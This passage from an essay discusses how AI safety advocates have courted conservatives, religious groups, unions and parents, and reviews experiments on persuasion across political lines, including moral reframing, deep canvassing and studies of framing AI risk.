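AE Studio started pitching AI safety to Republican policymakers before the 2024 election, in case Trump won. It describes the results in *Making a conservative case for alignment* (2024). Its staff met people from the House's AI task force, senior congressional aides and think-tank researchers. The staff began with the basics, such as how little developers understand about what happens inside their models. They then gave examples of weak security at leading laboratories and talked about Chinese theft of American technology.

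The staff held back their policy ideas until listeners had absorbed this. Some listeners then proposed measures themselves, including more money for the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tested models at the time. AE Studio's main proposal was a research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to find ways to make AI systems both safer and more useful. It told Republicans that they could support this without slowing the industry.

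That offer was easy to like because the government would pay for research and the companies would have to do nothing. A warm reception for it is poor evidence that the same people would vote for audits or halt orders. AE Studio is also the only source for how the meetings went, and it had an interest in the outcome, since it was proposing the kind of research it does itself, as it acknowledged. The post describes interest from policymakers but no resulting bill or budget. AE Studio also took Trump's remarks about "super duper AI" as a sign of sympathy, which looks too hopeful now that he has called the danger a hoax.

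AE Studio's advice about messengers has held up better. It wanted more "genuine conservatives (not just people who are kinda pretending to be)" to explain the technology to lawmakers, which is close to the identity vouching that worked in prison reform. Some safety groups have since hired such people. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, is a former Republican communications strategist. He said in a National Review article, which the Christian radio programme Point of View reposted as *AI Threat to Children*, that people in the field were putting aside their other political differences. Jason Van Beek, who handles government affairs for the Future of Life Institute, is a former aide to the Republican Senate leader John Thune.

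Both men signed the 2026 letter from Humans First, alongside Bannon and Amy Kremer, according to Developments Today's *A new political bloc enters the AI regulation fight*. The signatories asked Trump to require the tests by executive order, and compared them to government oversight of aircraft and nuclear power. They worried about cyberattacks, biological threats, elections, financial systems and military operations, and did not trust the companies to police themselves.

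A safety researcher could have written much of that list, and signatories such as Steinhauser and Van Beek made the letter partly the movement's own work, so it is weaker evidence of spontaneous demand from Trump's supporters than it first appears. But Bannon and Kremer risked their reputations with those supporters by signing. The letter did not persuade Trump.

### Geoffrey Miller at the National Conservatism conference

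Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, took a much more combative approach. He had been an effective altruist for years, and in a comment on the 2022 survey he asked why people who would see a racial imbalance as a sign of discrimination were so relaxed about a political one. In September 2025 he spoke at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, which had about 1,200 registered attendees, including members of the Trump administration. He published the text as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025), where he argued that AI safety should not be a partisan issue and that the movement was neglecting possible allies on the right.

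Miller introduced himself as a conservative, a patriot and a parent. He said that superintelligence would ruin five things his listeners cared about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He spent little time on extinction, because he had found that many people dismiss it as too speculative or distant. Most of the talk was about what would happen if humanity survived. He said that AI tutors would teach children the values of left-wing San Francisco, and that permanent unemployment would leave every family dependent on the state. He also said that AI companions would put young people off marriage, and that the industry would replace God with a machine.

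Miller asked for a worldwide halt to superintelligence development, backed by treaties and strict regulation. He also wanted a campaign to stigmatise the people building it as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation" and apostates. By his account, the audience asked good questions and conservative media followed up. Joe Allen of Bannon's *War Room* interviewed him. Six months later, Allen spoke for the right at the first Humans First meeting in New York.

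The strongest criticism came from people who already shared Miller's fear of AI. Kaj Sotala, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, had expected to support the talk but made two objections. One was that Miller had included "rationalists" among the people who treat superintelligence as a substitute for religion. Rationalists, the community around LessWrong, did much of the early work on AI risk, and conservatives who believed Miller would have a reason to ignore the rationalists.

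Sotala also objected that Miller had said he did not want a partisan issue and then described AI as "a thing pushed by Those Evil Liberals". Winning over national conservatives this way could drive other people away. A liberal who heard that AI could be used to spread left-wing values might decide to support it. Others with no opinion about AI might take the opposite side from the national conservatives out of habit.

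Miller replied that he was looking for arguments that would appeal about equally to people with different values. Conservatives tend to care more about the dignity of work and the sanctity of marriage, so he had told them how superintelligence would damage both. He would talk to liberals about the wealth gap between AI trillionaires and people without jobs. By his account, he was adapting his examples to his listeners without presenting AI safety as a conservative cause.

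This is a good defence of his choice of subjects. Mass unemployment could both harm families and widen inequality, so he could give both speeches honestly. But it doesn't answer the complaint about how he described the other side. He told the audience that most American AI developers were liberal atheists and that lobbyists wanted the administration to help "our political enemies". He could hardly repeat that to liberals, who could read it anyway because he had posted it online. A speaker who adapts a message could avoid this problem by asking whether the other audience would feel attacked if they read it.

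Miller was less conciliatory about the rationalists. He thought that regulation and treaties would not be enough without moral stigma, and that technical safety research was often "safety-washing", which made reckless companies look responsible. He said elsewhere in the discussion that he had meant only that rationalists overlap with the AI industry, and that he considered himself a rationalist in many ways. A reader who supported the talk thought it had prepared conservatives to listen to safety researchers. Another thought that the movement's first duty was to give people an accurate understanding of the risks, and that stigmatising everyone in the industry would not do this.

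One sympathetic reader asked Miller whether he really opposed atheism and genetic engineering, since pretending to would disrespect his audience. Miller answered that he was an agnostic after decades as an atheist, and that he accepted gradual genetic improvement but not the replacement of humanity by machines. He therefore shared the audience's politics but was something of an outsider on religion. A Christian listener who later learned he was agnostic might feel misled by his speech, in which he called AI developers apostates to "our faith".

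It is also unclear how far Miller's audience would follow him on policy. A critic on LessWrong doubted that nationalists, some of whom want to leave the United Nations, would support international controls on computing power. Miller had anticipated this objection by arguing that America and China were racing toward the same disaster, so each would want to stop once it understood the danger. Bannon, who is close to this audience, wants a ban on superintelligence but no cooperation with China. Another reader thought such disagreements did not matter much, since allies need not agree about everything.

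Sotala's fear has not come true on any visible scale. A year after the talk, many Democrats were campaigning against the AI industry, and conservatives' dislike of it had led very few of them to defend it. But most voters never heard of Miller, so this is weak evidence about what would happen if prominent Republicans spoke the way he did.

### Churches and other religious bodies

Religious leaders were writing about AI before the safety movement tried to recruit them. In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, with Microsoft and IBM among the first signatories. Its principles include transparency, inclusion, impartiality and reliability. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it in January 2023, and leaders from several Asian religions followed in Hiroshima in July 2024. These later signatories were endorsing a text that Catholics had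 launched with technology companies, so their signatures are weak evidence of what a Muslim or Buddhist group would have asked for in its own statement.

The Vatican came closer to the movement's main worry in January 2025, when *Antiqua et nova*, from its departments for doctrine and culture, said that some researchers see AI as an "existential risk" and that this danger deserves serious attention. The passage comes from a discussion of autonomous weapons, and most of the document is about human dignity, work, education and relationships. Pope Leo XIV, elected that May, also called AI a challenge to dignity, justice and labour. A Catholic could cite these statements to support government checks on AI without thinking much about superintelligence.

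Some evangelicals have a theological reason to doubt the AI safety movement's central claim that AI could cause human extinction. In 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published a statement of principles on AI that dozens of evangelical leaders signed. It said that Christians need not fear the future, because nothing people create can defeat God's plan or supplant humanity. Someone who believes this could still accept that AI might kill a great many people.

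In May 2025, the evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote an open letter to Trump. They welcomed AI tools that could cure diseases but opposed machines smarter than people that nobody knows how to control. Their argument does not depend on predicting extinction. Both men had advised Trump, and Rodriguez, who leads a large network of Hispanic churches, could also speak to Latino Christians, whom a secular research institute would struggle to reach.

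The movement could also recruit through believers who already belong to it. EA for Christians tries to interest Christians in effective altruism, although AI is only one of its subjects. Bauman's *EA for Christians Annual Survey results* covers 78 people who responded in 2022. The overwhelming majority had known about effective altruism before they found the group. Of the 50 who completed the full survey, about half said the group had significantly increased their involvement. Such a group can evidently help believers feel that they belong, but these results don't show that it reaches many new people.

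### Unions, parents and communities near data centres

Unions often want to decide how their members use AI, which is different from wanting companies to stop building it. In July 2025, the American Federation of Teachers, whose president spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, announced a training academy for teachers with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The union has also helped fund Guardrails Alliance. This is not necessarily contradictory, but safety groups should expect the union to bargain with developers as well as campaign against them.

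The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, went further towards the AI safety movement's concerns. Its members went on strike in 2023 and won rules on consent and pay for digital copies of performers. The next year, the union urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that he later vetoed, even though the bill would not have improved actors' pay. Unions that have already fought over AI may be easier to interest in frontier models than other unions, but a single endorsement is weak evidence for this.

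Parents have had more influence over companies. In September 2025 Josh Hawley led a Senate hearing at which parents described how chatbots had driven their children to suicide or other harm. According to Point of View, OpenAI and Character.AI, the companies at the centre of the hearing, brought in new protections for teenagers. But OpenAI's chief executive soon suggested the company would relax most of its restrictions in many cases. In a poll by the Institute for Family Studies, 90% of Americans wanted families to be able to sue AI companies that contributed to a child's harm, and the same share wanted Congress to put protecting children ahead of the industry's growth.

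Hawley sponsored a product liability bill as well as his testing bill, so parents who worked with him shared an ally with the safety movement. This gives safety advocates an opportunity to approach these parents, but they would need to be candid about their aims. A bereaved parent who agrees to speak for a chatbot bill has not agreed to speak about superintelligence, and could reasonably resent being used that way.

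In Memphis, a largely Black community came into conflict with Elon Musk's frontier AI company, xAI, over air pollution rather than the AI it was training. xAI had installed gas turbines to power its Colossus data centre, close to neighbourhoods in the south of the city that already had heavy industry. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, threatened to sue under the Clean Air Act. The following month, the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines.

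A commenter on Miller's talk suggested that the movement should start from grievances like this one, including data centres in rural towns, and leave out abstract ideas such as superintelligence. That would be more respectful than asking the residents of south Memphis to worry about something else. It might also slow a developer down if permits became harder to get. But xAI could satisfy the residents by buying cleaner turbines and still train the same model. In rural areas, too, a company can often resolve complaints about noise or electricity bills without changing its AI.

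### Outside North America and Europe

People outside the West have built their own AI safety organisations. The ILINA Program, which Kenyan researchers started in Nairobi in 2022, trains Africans to work on AI safety and governance. Its fellows can study AI risks from the perspective of countries that import AI systems and have little say over their design. Concordia AI, founded in Beijing in 2020, advises Chinese developers and explains Chinese work on AI safety to foreigners. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing frontier risks with the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a major state-backed research centre.

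Neither organisation can make a government act, and the framework is voluntary. Concordia AI may still be better placed than any American group to help with the treaty Sanders wants, because Chinese officials and engineers can talk to it without appearing to take instructions from Washington. ILINA's influence would probably come more slowly, as its fellows move into universities and governments.

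### Envoys, borrowed concerns and control

A safety group that wants to reach a new community can send one of its own staff or hire someone who already belongs there. A staff member knows the subject and can start at once, which matters to anyone who expects dangerous systems soon. A new hire from the community takes longer to train but already knows which arguments will sound foreign there. Van Beek's years with Thune also gave him contacts that an outsider could not have made in a few months. But one hire may not be enough, because a lone conservative in an office full of progressives may leave, as the figures on effective altruists suggest some do. A commenter on *EA Survey 2022* thought Christian conservatives would never join effective altruism and would need a "totally separate cultural infrastructure", probably one they built themselves.

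The group must also decide whether to adopt the community's existing concern or ask the community to adopt the group's. Helping with an existing concern is quicker and builds trust, but it serves the movement's main purpose only where the remedy also restrains frontier developers. An office that tests chatbots might later test more dangerous models, whereas a limit on turbine emissions could not be extended in this way. Without such a connection, the group could still help out of goodwill, though it should not count the result as progress on catastrophic risk. SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047 suggests that some partners will eventually take up the movement's concern.

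Collecting signatures for a finished document is much easier than sharing decisions about what it says. The Rome Call gained supporters from many religions without its sponsors having to renegotiate the text. But people who only sign a document have little reason to lobby for it and can't be expected to defend details they never discussed. Partners who help write a proposal are more likely to work for it, though they may also remove something the safety movement wanted.

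Even when advocates lose control of a group completely, the result can be tolerable. The conservatives who took over Humans First later asked Trump for compulsory testing, one of the safety movement's main demands.

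## What experiments show about persuading people across political and cultural lines

Geoffrey Miller could not tell whether a different speech would have persuaded his conservative audience more. Researchers can test such questions by giving different messages to randomly chosen groups of people and comparing their opinions afterwards. They have often done this on climate change, immigration and gay rights, but much less often on AI.

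### Arguing from the listener's values

Miller's method resembles what psychologists call "moral reframing", or arguing for a position from values the listener already holds. The idea builds on surveys in which American liberals stressed fairness and protection from harm more than conservatives did, and loyalty, authority and purity less. Feinberg and Willer (2013) reported in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes* that conservatives supported environmental laws more after reading about purity than after reading about harm.

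Advocates seldom appeal to the other side's values unprompted. In *From Gulf to Bridge*, Feinberg and Willer (2015) asked 93 liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, and offered a chance of a $50 bonus for persuasive arguments. Only 9% appealed to a conservative value, while 34% contradicted one, for example by telling readers to keep their religion out of the law. Among conservatives asked to convince liberals that English should be the official language, 8% appealed to a liberal value.

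The two psychologists then wrote short articles of their own and showed them to between 258 and 306 people in each experiment. The last column shows how much more support the reframed article drew from its intended readers than the usual one did.

| Position | Intended readers | Usual argument | Reframed argument | Extra support, on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the Affordable Care Act | Conservatives | Health care is a right | Uninsured people spread disease | 0.38 |
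| Keep military spending high | Liberals | The military unites the nation | The military helps poor people get ahead | 0.52 |
| Allow same-sex marriage | Conservatives | Citizens deserve equal treatment | Same-sex couples are patriotic Americans | 0.58 |

In the marriage experiment, conservatives who read the patriotic article were 0.52 points more supportive than those who instead read about the history of skiing, so the article increased support rather than just avoiding offence.

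These are large effects, but participants answered right after reading, and the "conservatives" were not very conservative. The estimates for conservatives describe someone one standard deviation to the right of the average participant. Because most participants leaned left, that person scored only about 4.7 to 4.9 in the health care and marriage experiments, on a scale where 4 meant moderate and 7 meant very conservative. A more conservative audience, such as Steve Bannon's, might react differently. Reframing an argument can also insult an ally. The health care article called uninsured people unclean, so a coalition that included them could hardly publish it.

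A much larger test gives the method some support. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy*. One message, which Feinberg and Willer helped to write, described national parks as pure and sacred. It raised financial support by six points on a 100-point index that combined donations with a commitment to move money out of banks that fund fossil fuels. Among Republicans it raised support by seven points, while most of the other messages had little effect on them. The researchers contacted everyone again two weeks later, but only a quarter replied, too few to show whether the effects had lasted.

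Other attempts have gone less well. *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (Voit, Twardawski and Fischer, 2026) repeated a 2016 experiment that presented conservation as patriotic. Across two studies, appeals to conservative values did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives, according to FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. *Moral Framing Effects on Environmental Attitudes*, a 2025 test on people the researchers described as collectivist, found that arguments about care and arguments about sanctity both raised donations. The researchers warned that results from one culture may not apply to another.

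The results may be mixed partly because researchers guess participants' values from their politics. In the preprint *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) asked 3,455 people in three experiments what they valued most. Most liberals and most conservatives named care and compassion. A climate message that matched a person's top value worked modestly better across the political spectrum, but one that assumed the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives. A safety group preparing to address an evangelical congregation should therefore ask some congregants what worries them before writing about purity.

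### Long conversations at the door

Deep canvassing uses a long conversation instead of a short article. A canvasser asks a voter's opinion without judging it, tells a personal story, and invites the voter to tell one in return. The journal *Science* retracted the first well-known study of the method in 2015, after the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla helped expose irregularities in its data.

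Broockman and Kalla then ran a genuine test in Miami and published it in 2016. Canvassers talked for about ten minutes with randomly chosen voters about transgender people, and asked them to recall a time when someone had judged them for being different. A comparison group talked about recycling. Among the 501 people who came to the door, those who had talked about transgender people felt about ten points warmer towards them on a 100-point scale, and the change lasted at least three months. They also became more supportive of a law against discrimination, even after the researchers showed them opposing arguments.

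Effects in later experiments were smaller. In 2020 Kalla and Broockman reported three experiments in which 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters about immigration or transgender people. In the immigration experiment, exchanging stories moved attitudes by 0.08 of a standard deviation, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd, and the effect lasted at least four months. Otherwise identical conversations that used only arguments had no effect.

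The method is slow, since each canvasser in those three experiments reached about 30 voters. It is also unclear how well it would work for AI, because the experiments concerned prejudice against groups of people, and a voter's view of compulsory audits isn't that kind of prejudice. A parent can tell a neighbour how a chatbot harmed a child, but nobody has a personal story about superintelligence, so canvassers might win lasting support for rules on chatbots more easily than for a power to halt a model.

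### Party leaders as messengers

An advocate who addresses Republicans about AI has to compete with Trump's dismissal of the danger. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested whether a leader's opposition makes supporters less receptive to an argument. They tested 48 messages on 24 policy issues with about 4,500 Americans. Some participants also learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed with the message.

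The leaders' positions influenced people, often more than the arguments did. But the arguments worked about as well on people who knew their leader disagreed as on people who did not. Rand, one of the researchers, explains in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed* that partisans treated the leader's view and the argument as two separate pieces of evidence and combined them. Suppose an argument for audits raises Republican support by four points and Trump's opposition lowers it by six. Support then falls by two points instead of six. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalysed the data and got the same results. That makes an error in the calculations unlikely, though it does not show that a new sample would respond the same way.

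The experiment gave people the leaders' positions without the reasons and talking points that partisan media normally add. A Republican who hears every night why AI safety is a hoax may be harder to persuade. Votes in Congress can also act as cues. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking* cites work by Hill and Huber, who found that people moved their opinions towards their party's position after being told how each party had voted on a bill. If House Democrats passed an audit bill without Republican votes, news of the vote might turn some Republican voters against audits. This supports Green-Lowe's advice to seek sponsors from both parties.

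An endorsement from the listener's own side should likewise add to the other reasons to agree. The prison reformers relied on this when they let conservatives speak for them. But a show of bipartisan unity may not be enough. Goldwert and colleagues tested a message about Biden and Mitch McConnell celebrating an infrastructure law together, and it did not rank first on any of their four main measures.

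### Coppock and parallel persuasion

In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock draws on a series of randomised experiments. He found that when Democrats and Republicans receive the same information, both usually shift their views in the direction it supports, by similar small amounts. People who dislike a message rarely shift against it. He therefore disputes the assumption behind moral reframing that different people need different arguments. He limits his claim to information and arguments, and accepts that cues from party leaders can push the parties apart.

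When evidence shifts both parties' opinions equally in the same direction, the gap between them remains. If 70% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans favour audits, and a report on dangerous models raises support in each group by three points, the gap is still 20 points. But a majority of Republicans now favours audits, which may matter more to a Republican senator than the size of the gap.

If Coppock is right, an advocate should usually spend money on reaching more people before spending it on separate messages for each group. Suppose a general message persuades 4% of the people who receive it and a tailored one persuades 5%. If tailoring costs so much that the campaign reaches 500 people instead of 1,000, it persuades 25 people instead of 40. To break even, the tailored message would have to be twice as effective as the general one. A tailored message may also offend people outside its intended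 audience, a risk that Miller took.

The marriage experiment fits Coppock's view poorly. Conservatives who read the usual argument for equal treatment were no more supportive than those who read about skiing, but the patriotic argument increased their support. However, Coppock's evidence is broader, and the marriage experiment had a small sample of 261 people split into three groups. The findings are also partly compatible, since a plain account of what AI systems can do may shift everyone's views, while the effect of a moral argument depends more on who hears it.

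Messengers would still be useful if everyone's views moved in parallel, but mainly for reaching an audience. A listener to Bannon's *War Room* won't hear the Center for AI Safety's arguments unless someone Bannon trusts presents them on the programme. The same is true of sermons and union newsletters, where outsiders cannot buy access to the audience.

### Experiments on AI

People in AI ethics have long worried that talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about extinction, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, while a control group saw none.

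The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who saw them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a hint that the headlines distracted from those harms. But that result narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. People thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw.

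This is reassuring for a broad alliance, because safety researchers can apparently talk about extinction without making the public care less about their partners' causes. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, points out that the finding concerns individuals and leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. A Senate committee has limited time for hearings, so one issue may still displace another there even if voters worry about both. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples for ideology, but their main results are averages for whole samples, so they don't show whether evangelical Republicans and secular Democrats react to such headlines in the same way.

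In a second experiment, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) studied what kind of regulation people want. The 14,239 participants in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States chose between invented proposals whose features varied at random, a design called a conjoint experiment. Because the features varied separately, the researchers could work out how much each one added to a proposal's appeal.

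These proposals varied in their aim (safety or innovation), who would write the rules (governments or technology firms), and whether the rules would be national or international. People chose proposals aimed at safety roughly 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. That gap understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs. Where the aims differed, simple arithmetic suggests that about 60% chose safety. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. Americans preferred governments to firms but had no clear preference between national and international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Neither result suggests much public pressure for the treaty Sanders wants.

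Left-right ideology made no difference to these preferences, whereas people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable leaned more towards safety. This fits the single-issue camp's hope that voters have not yet divided along party lines on AI. But the researchers pooled seven countries and measured ideology with three questions about equality, ownership and the role of government, not by party, so American Republicans could still differ from Democrats. Choosing "safety" in a hypothetical proposal also doesn't commit anyone to supporting a particular measure, such as an emergency halt order.

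These experiments did not test moral reframing on AI, and it may not suit the subject. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI. They compared 209 conclusions about existential risk and found that optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Values and definitions mattered more in arguments about AI companions.

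Podcast guests are not typical voters, but an advocate might have more success explaining to a sceptic why AI systems are hard to control than finding a moral value that makes extinction sound worse. Appeals to the listener's values may work better in debates about AI companions, where people disagree about what counts as a real relationship.

### How many people a message moves

If a survey finds that an article raises Republican support for audits from 50% to 54%, the article has added 40 supporters for every 1,000 Republicans who read it. This holds only if the survey measured the share of people who agree. A four-point rise in an average score could mean that everyone's opinion of audits improved slightly but nobody switched from opposing them to supporting them.

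People in a survey are paid to read, while people who receive an advertisement often ignore it. If half pay attention, the campaign moves 20 per 1,000. Persuasion also fades. Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby found in 2018 that newspaper opinion pieces still had an effect a month later, which is better than many messages manage. If half the effect survives until a vote, ten people remain. Opponents will reply, and if their advertisements win back four of those ten, the campaign has moved six people per 1,000:

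1,000 × 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 6

All four fractions are invented, but the answer is realistic in size. Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 political advertisements from 2016 with about 34,000 people. The average advertisement changed vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points, or seven people per 1,000, before any decay.

In a House district with 150,000 Republican voters, a campaign that reached all of them would persuade 900. That would shift Republican opinion there by 0.6 percentage points, too little for most polls to detect. But the representative's office would notice if all 900 wrote to it.

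### Opinions and organisations

Most people who change their minds take no further action. In the control group of the climate megastudy, 65% said they would attend a march, but only 16% reported sharing a video online. Messages can increase action as well as agreement. One that described protecting the environment as patriotic raised the odds of writing to a representative by 27%, which would increase the share of people writing from the control group's 41% to about 47%. But the researchers delivered the letters, so participants had to do far less than a union member who gives up a Saturday to lobby.

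A coalition also recruits organisations, whose leaders answer to members and donors and have other causes to protect. Persuading 6% more teachers to worry about superintelligence would not necessarily lead their union to spend money on an audit bill. Leaders may also be harder to persuade. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people with high incomes, a university education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else, although they supported government authority more.

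None of these experiments measured whether a partner, such as a parents' group, stays in a coalition after giving up something it wanted in a compromise.

Safety groups could test recruitment directly. A group could randomly assign 200 congregations to receive the same invitation from either a local pastor or a safety researcher, with 100 congregations in each half. It could then count how many sent someone to a first meeting, how many later visited a legislator, and how many were still involved after the bill lost a provision they wanted. With samples of this size, a difference between 10% and 25% would be enough to rule out chance with reasonable confidence, but a difference of a few points would not.
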